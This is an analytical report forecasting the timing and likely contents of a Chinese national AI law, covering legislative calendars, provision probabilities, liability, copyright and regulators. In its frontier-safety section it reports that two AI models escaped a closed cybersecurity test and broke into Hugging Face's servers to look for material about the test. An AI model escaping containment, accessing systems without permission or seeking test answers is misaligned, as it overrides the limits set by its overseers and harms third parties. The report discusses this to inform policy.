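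An AI law would normally take effect some time after it passed. The Data Security Law took effect less than three months after it passed, and the private economy law after 20 days. The revised Trademark Law, which passed on 26 June 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. If an AI law required companies to obtain permits or reorganise their compliance, a similar gap of about six months would be more practical, so a law passed in late 2027 might not apply until mid-2028.

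### Why March 2028 matters

The current Standing Committee's term ends in March 2028, when a new NPC meets for the first time and elects a new committee. This is a soft deadline because Chinese bills do not expire with the term. For example, the revision of the Counterespionage Law had two readings under the previous committee in 2022, and the current committee passed it in April 2023, the month after taking over.

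The date matters more for a bill that has not reached the legislature, because the State Council's term ends at the same time and a new cabinet, possibly with different ministers, would have to approve the draft. New ministers could reopen disputes that their predecessors had settled. The Communist Party is also due to hold its five-yearly congress in autumn 2027, and the resulting leadership changes could delay a decision on a difficult bill or give it a new sponsor.

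The Standing Committee also has many other bills to finish first. Its 2026 plan listed 34 for continued or first review, and 14 had passed by 6 November. The remaining 20 included bills on bankruptcy, state assets, childcare and criminal procedure. Changhao counted six new laws and major changes to 13 existing ones in all of 2025. Ministries and legislators who want their bills passed before the term ends will compete for space on the agenda, and many of those bills already have a title and a draft.

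This backlog could also help an AI law. The leadership could decide that the term should not end without a law on a subject it mentions so often, and tell the Standing Committee to make room for one. The legislature can act quickly on a project missing from its list. The revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law was not in the Standing Committee's 2026 plan, though it was in the State Council's, and Xinhua reported its passage in August.

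An AI bill could also go to the full NPC for final approval. The Standing Committee reviewed the law on national development planning three times in 2025, then left the final vote to the full NPC, which passed the law in March 2026 at the session that Changhao (2026) covered. An AI bill on the same schedule would have three readings in 2027 and a final vote in March 2028. Officials have called the planned AI law "foundational", but they have not suggested this route.

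If the term ends without a bill, the next five-year legislative plan could be the first to list an AI law by title. The last two plans came out in September 2018 and September 2023, so the next would be due around September 2028. If an AI law entered the top category then and took as long as the two data laws, it would pass in mid-2031.

### What forecasters have said

Experts have published few dated forecasts. Geopolitechs estimated in July 2024 that China would not pass a general AI law for at least two or three years, which puts the earliest date between July 2026 and July 2027. July 2026 has already passed without a bill. The estimate gives no latest date, so it is of little use for the years after 2027.

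In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences set priorities for the next three to five years but gave no date for a unified AI law. Zhi wanted the current stage of lawmaking to fill gaps within the existing framework of specialised legislation. That is compatible with a unified law before 2031, but Zhi does not seem to expect one within months.

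Cowhig (2026) made a more definite claim in a December 2026 post on a translation blog, *PRC National People's Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft*, writing that a draft "will be discussed in 2027 and then enacted either then or in 2028". The post offers a ChatGPT answer as evidence and cites no official schedule. The prompt had already stated that the NPC was set to pass an AI law the next year, so the answer is not independent evidence that it will. The fast cases show that these dates are possible, but the post gives no good reason to treat them as settled.

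The legislative record suggests a somewhat later date. A reasonable estimate is a 30% chance of a first reading in 2027 and about a 10% chance of passage before the term ends in March 2028. The finance bill, which took 13 months to go from gaining a title to a first reading, suggests an intermediate timeline. If AI legislation gained a title in May 2027 and moved at the same pace, the Standing Committee would take it up in June 2028. The usual 6 to 14 months of review would put passage between December 2028 and August 2029.

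### The 2027 plan

The Standing Committee had not published its 2027 legislative plan by early December 2026, which is normal. If it follows the 2026 plan's schedule, its leaders will decide within weeks how the 2027 plan treats AI legislation, but the decision may not become public until May.

The first public clue could come in March 2027, when the committee's chair reports to the full NPC on the year ahead. A first reading in 2027 would become much more likely if the chair lists an AI law among the bills, and less likely if the chair promises only research, as in 2026. Even then, the committee could add a bill later.

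The two plans due around May should be more informative. The clearest change would be for an AI bill to appear on the State Council's list for submission, with a ministry listed beside it, or on the Standing Committee's list for first review. Even then, the bill might not get a reading in 2027. The revision of the Teachers Law was on both lists in 2026 but was not on the agenda in August or November. If the plans still mention AI only as a subject, without naming a bill, the 2026 record suggests that a first reading before 2028 is unlikely.

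## What is an AI law likely to contain?

China's AI law will probably be a fairly short framework statute. It would promote the industry, require human control of AI and set stricter duties for riskier uses, while leaving most of the detail to ministries and technical standards. Scholars have also proposed a general permit system, a new AI regulator and a copyright exception for training data, but the government has not publicly committed to any of these.

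The table gives rough chances that a law passed by 2030 would contain each provision. They are judgements from limited evidence.

| Possible provision | Chance |
|---|---|
| State support for the industry, data and computing power | 95% |
| A principle that humans must stay in control of AI | 90% |
| Different duties for different levels of risk | 85% |
| Support for open-source AI | 85% |
| A legal basis for filing and safety assessment | 75% |
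| A general division of responsibility between developers, providers and users | 70% |
| Special duties for the most capable models | 50% |
| An explicit copyright exception for training | 30% |
| A new general permit for high-risk AI | 20% |
| A new national AI regulator | 10% |

### A framework law or a detailed code?

The government's usual phrase, "healthy development", suggests growth with enough regulation to keep it safe and orderly. Bills from the provinces and cities now legislating on AI show how much a law with that aim can cover. According to 瞭望, all of them have "promotion" in the title. But they also bring together national requirements on safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling.

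In November, a planning official added the word "foundational", which points more clearly to a framework. Li Shiliang, an NPC delegate and head of the Sichuan lawyers' association, had used the same word in a March interview with 环球时报 (2026), the Chinese-language Global Times. Li wanted a higher-ranking law to set general principles, basic systems and the division of powers and responsibilities, because existing rules only responded to particular problems.

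Dai Xin of Peking University asked for something similar in the July interview with Legal Daily. Dai wanted the law to concentrate on a top-level framework with two layers, one listing the social values and rights that everyone in the AI industry must take seriously and the other settling who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Dai also wanted companies to have clear ways to comply when they handle data and build and deploy models, which would need more detail than a statement of principles.

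Wang Ruomeng, the planning official who used the word "foundational", also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin. The general law can stay short if these standards and the separate rules on data and algorithms cover the technical questions.

The main alternative is a code like the EU AI Act, which has 113 articles and 13 annexes and sets out banned practices and high-risk uses in the law itself. Officials have not explicitly ruled this out. Xu Anbiao, who sits on the NPC's Standing Committee and its Constitution and Law Committee, told 环球时报 in March that the level and form of AI legislation still needed study. Two months later the State Council promised "comprehensive legislation", which settled only part of that question.

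China's 2021 Data Security Law is a useful comparison because it is also a broad technology statute involving several regulators, yet it has only 55 articles. Article 21 grades data by its importance and the harm that misuse could cause, but ministries and local governments draw up the detailed lists of "important data". The CASS Model Law's criteria for its negative list closely follow this article, so legislators already have wording they could adapt.

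The Data Security Law still created some firm duties. Those who process important data must name a person in charge and send regular risk assessments to regulators. Anyone who endangers national security by violating the rules on the most sensitive data can be fined up to 10 million yuan. But the State Council's detailed regulations on network data took effect only in January 2025, more than three years after the law. AI companies could face a similar wait for detailed rules if China passes a framework law.

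An AI law could also be much thinner and, like the Private Economy Promotion Law, mostly restate existing policy. The Personal Information Protection Law is much more detailed, giving people a long list of rights and companies specific duties. But its drafters had fewer binding national rules to build on than the drafters of an AI law will have.

An AI law would probably most resemble the Data Security Law, since officials want to promote AI and also impose some safety duties. A framework law like that, or an even less detailed one, seems about three times as likely as a detailed code.

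### Support for industry, data and computing power

The law is almost certain to include a chapter on promoting AI. At a State Council meeting on 16 October 2026, Premier Li Qiang's government called for more high-quality data and for computing capacity and electricity supply to grow together, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). The government also promises national datasets for AI, state purchases of computing services and cheaper computing for small firms in its new five-year plan, as Paul Triolo explained in the DigiChina forum.

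Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wanted the law to give innovation and development a prominent place. He asked for a commitment to fund AI research, better protection of intellectual property, and measures to train and attract skilled people. He also wanted regulators to use sandboxes and tolerate some honest mistakes.

The chapter may restrain some investment as well as encourage it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum that local governments had rushed to build data centres, often without regard for demand or local grid capacity. The central government now wants more control over where they are built. Huang Yong, a competition law specialist at the University of International Business and Economics, also warned a Beijing seminar about surplus computing power and misallocated resources, as reported in Beijing News' *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？北京这场研讨会专家给出建言*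 (2026). A law that simply told every local government to build more capacity would make these problems worse.

Some local bills cover newer parts of the AI business. Guangdong's and Hangzhou's have provisions on the "token economy", in which companies measure and sell AI services by the token, a small unit of text or other data that a model processes. Several local bills also support one-person companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told 瞭望 that legislators' focus had moved from applying a new technology to cultivating a new kind of economy. A national law might mention these ideas, but business models change too quickly for it to regulate them closely.

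### Risk grades, permits and filing

Stricter duties for riskier AI have wide support. The State Council's October meeting called for different measures in different industries and for stronger risk assessment. Shenzhen and Shanghai already treat high-risk uses differently from others, and the new local bills put more weight on how people use a system. Wen thought so much agreement between local governments made their rules a useful reference for national lawmakers.

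The basis for the grades is less clear. Dong Yulan, who heads the AI division of Hangzhou's planning agency, told 瞭望 that the level of supervision should depend on the use, the system's degree of intelligence and a prior risk assessment. Dong wanted regulators to adjust the level over time and to have room to write detailed risk lists later. This is a good reason to expect the national law to contain a general principle and no fixed list of high-risk systems.

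Such a law would be easy to update but would give companies little certainty on the day it passed. Unless legislators also set binding criteria for how regulators write the lists, a ministry could expand the strictest category almost at will.

An AI law looks much more likely to require filing than a new permit. Zhi proposes giving filing and safety assessment a higher legal rank as one of his priorities for the next three to five years. This would build on procedures that companies and regulators already know. Nanjing's and Hangzhou's bills would also allow limited trials of innovative products whose risks remain uncertain, which suits a system with few advance permits.

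A general permit requirement for high-risk AI would slow the spread of AI, which the State Council wants to speed up. Ministries also could not create one through departmental rules. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, they would need a law or a State Council measure. New permits for a few uses, on top of the existing ones for cars and medical products, are more plausible than a general permit.

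### Who would regulate

Officials have not publicly said who would enforce an AI law, so the best guide is the present arrangement, in which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads and other ministries supervise their own fields. This arrangement also fits the State Council's wish for different measures in different industries. Legal 500 describes it as a deliberate choice to build AI governance into the existing administrative system.

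An AI law could divide responsibility among agencies in almost the same way as the Data Security Law. Article 6 of that law makes industry ministries responsible for data in their own fields, gives the police and state security agencies their usual roles and has the CAC coordinate online data security. The planning agency is a possible rival to the CAC as coordinator because it often makes statements about AI legislation, but it has far less experience policing AI services.

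The law itself is unlikely to create a new AI agency. China usually reorganises its ministries through reform plans that accompany a new government. One such plan created the National Data Administration in 2023, and the next would normally come in March 2028. If legislators passed the AI law around then, they could refer to "the competent department" and let the government decide later which department that is.

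Dai's request for a clear division of decision-making power would be hard to meet with such a vague phrase, because companies would still not know which ministry had the final say on a general-purpose model used in hospitals, schools and banks.

### Liability

Experts broadly agree that the law should state who is responsible when AI causes harm. Zhi wanted the law to separate the responsibilities of developers, providers and users, and to improve compensation and dispute resolution. At the Beijing seminar, Yu Fei, a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, argued that a company's liability should match its conduct and its degree of control. Yu also warned that scattered rules and unclear responsibility made compliance more expensive.

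Control is a sensible test of responsibility but can be difficult to apply. The developer controls how it trains a model, a provider controls the service it builds on that model, and a user controls the request. If an AI agent makes a serious mistake after hundreds of small steps, each can plausibly blame the others. A statute could require them to keep enough records for a court to find out what happened.

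Experts disagree more about what kind of liability should apply. Pan Weijiang, the law dean at Beihang University, told the seminar that it was too early to debate giving AI legal personality. Pan would treat AI as an object and base legislation on product liability and risk grades. But the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service in China's first case on an AI hallucination, according to Legal 500.

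Whether the law treats AI as a product or a service would affect what victims have to prove. Under China's Civil Code, someone harmed by a product must show that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was at fault. Someone harmed by a service usually has to prove that the provider was at fault. Lawmakers could apply product liability to robots and medical devices and fault-based liability to chatbots, but many products now combine a device with a service.

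The Supreme People's Court also based its September opinion mainly on fault, so fault-based liability is the most likely general rule. Rules for particular industries may then follow, as in the road traffic bill. A reversed burden of proof for high-risk AI, which the academic drafters wanted, is possible, but no official has publicly supported it.

### Training data and copyright

The government clearly wants developers to have more data. According to Triolo, the new five-year plan includes a framework for the "reasonable use" of AI training data. The Chinese term for fair use literally translates as "reasonable use", so the planners may have a copyright exception in mind. They could equally mean broader rules on how companies obtain and share data.

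Zhi wanted rules on the lawful use of training data and on profit sharing, which suggests that some data owners should be paid. This is more consistent with licensing or compulsory payment than with free use of everything on the internet.

Caixin's example of the problem the Zhejiang draft is meant to solve is whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission. Any clear answer will upset either AI developers or copyright owners, so lawmakers have a reason to avoid one. They could promise to balance the two interests and leave the rest to copyright law.

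China could create a copyright exception without an AI law. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists permitted uses and allows other laws and administrative regulations to add more. The State Council could therefore create an exception by regulation, and it already plans to revise the rules implementing the Copyright Law. This is the main reason for estimating only a 30% chance that the AI law will contain an explicit exception.

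### Open-source models

An AI law will very likely support open source in some form. In its 2026 work report, the government promised to support open-source AI communities, as Martin Chorzempa noted in the DigiChina forum. Dong defended Hangzhou's chapter on open source partly by pointing out that existing law had no clear rules on the subject.

But officials may not want every model to be open. *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites a Reuters report of 7 July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. A company can restrict foreign access to a model it offers as an online service, but not once anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

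A law that completely exempts free and open-source AI, as the Scholars' Draft would, therefore looks less likely than it did in 2024. Legislators could instead help ordinary open-source projects and let regulators set conditions for releasing the most powerful models. They could also limit developers' liability for misuse by others, in line with the Supreme People's Court's opinion.

### Safety of the most capable models

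Chinese leaders and official publications have discussed severe AI risks more openly since July 2026. At the World AI Conference that month, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", in ChinaTalk's translation. He also called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

Chinese commentators then gained a concrete example from America when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed cybersecurity test. The models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to look for material about the test. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, called for guardrails on frontier models. It also called for clear limits on AI agents' decisions and actions, with traceable records.

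China's rules would have done little to prevent a similar accident there, because they leave closed research mostly to a company's own ethics committee. Laws against hacking would apply only after the model had broken in. Requiring companies to secure internal tests and report serious incidents would fill a gap.

Qiushi itself followed with a much stronger warning on 16 November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that people did not expect and might even threaten human survival.

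According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The outlet matters because Qiushi explains the Party's thinking to officials. The warning also appeared in a shorter version of the essay on Qiushi's website on 27 November, so the editors evidently stood by it.

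Still, the essay is weak evidence of what a Chinese AI law would say. Qing did not propose a domestic statute or a slowdown in AI development. jacquesthibs points out that some may read the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Qing's proposed safeguards repeat Xi's July wording almost exactly, but the essay does not attribute the warning about human survival to Xi.

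Qing also wanted governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to make full use of AI in the real economy. The State Council had put even more weight on this at a meeting in October. Xinhua's summary of the meeting covers research, computing power, data, trials and industrial uses at some length, and safety in one sentence. The government also promises in the five-year plan to explore developing artificial general intelligence, so its support for growth extends to very capable systems.

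A law is therefore likely to include a firm statement on human control and general provisions on monitoring, warnings and emergencies, all of which Xi has personally endorsed. Special duties for the most capable models, such as safety tests before release, are about as likely as not. A power to halt a model's training is much less likely.

Lawmakers would probably avoid a fixed threshold for such duties. Qing argued that traditional assessments could not predict the limits of advanced AI agents, and a figure in a statute could soon be out of date. Regulators could set and revise thresholds more easily, although they would need access to unreleased models to know when a company had crossed one.

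Talks with the United States could also influence these provisions. President Trump said on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, that the two countries had agreed to develop "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account adds little detail, so it is too early to expect specific duties to come from the talks.

### Protection for workers, children and the public

An AI law is likely to include a clause on children, since regulators already require safeguards for them in recommendation algorithms, generative AI and AI companions. The clause would probably state a general duty to protect them and leave details such as age checks and time limits to those existing rules. Legislators could extend the duty to toys and other products that rules for online services don't cover.

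National officials have said less about jobs, but local governments have started to act. Nanjing's and Hangzhou's bills would require labour departments to monitor AI's effects on employment. Hangzhou's bill would also require the city to support training and new work for people whose jobs are at risk. Dong told 瞭望 that these provisions were meant to show that technical progress should not come at workers' expense.

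Zhi wanted the national law to protect fair treatment at work and prevent algorithmic discrimination. A general promise of this kind would be easy to include. A ban on dismissing people solely because of an AI decision would help workers more, but it would affect existing labour law and give employers more reason to oppose it.

Hangzhou's bill also has rules for officials who use AI to help make public decisions. They would have to publish the basic logic and main parameters and keep records of the whole process. A national version would make it easier for people to challenge the state, though neither Zhi nor Dai specifically asked for one in July.

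### What existing rules settle and what needs a statute

Standards and court rulings already settle many everyday questions about AI. Legal 500 counted 27 new national AI standards in 2025, and courts have applied general laws to several new kinds of dispute. For example, the Beijing Internet Court has ruled that the facial data used in face-swapping apps is personal information, and the Supreme People's Court has published a case in which cloning someone's voice without permission infringed their rights.

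| Question | Existing position | What a national law could add |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI content | Detailed rules and a mandatory standard | Little beyond a higher legal rank |
| Filing of public AI services | Established procedure run by the CAC | Larger penalties and wider coverage |
| Children and AI companions | Detailed rules since July 2026 | Protection in other products |
| Imitation of faces and voices | Courts apply the Civil Code and personal information law | Easier access to evidence |
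| Copyright in AI output | Courts consider human contribution but differ on how much is enough | A common test |
| Training on copyrighted works | No clear general exception | An exception, with or without payment |
| Closed tests of powerful models | Mostly internal ethics review | Outside checks and incident reports |
| Harm from chatbots and agents | Mainly fault, under general law and the court's opinion | Rules on proof and shared responsibility |

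Only some of the additions require a law. The State Council could create permits or a copyright exception by regulation, and ministries could require more safety tests. But under China's Legislation Law, only a law can set the basic rules of civil liability, so the legislature would have to act if the government wanted a fundamentally different liability system for AI companies.

Penalties are another practical reason for higher-ranking legislation. A 2021 State Council notice normally caps the fines ministries can create in their own rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan in certain cases involving harm to health or financial security. For a large AI company, a fine at that limit would cost far less than delaying a major release by a week. The CASS Model Law and the Scholars' Draft would allow fines hundreds of times larger.
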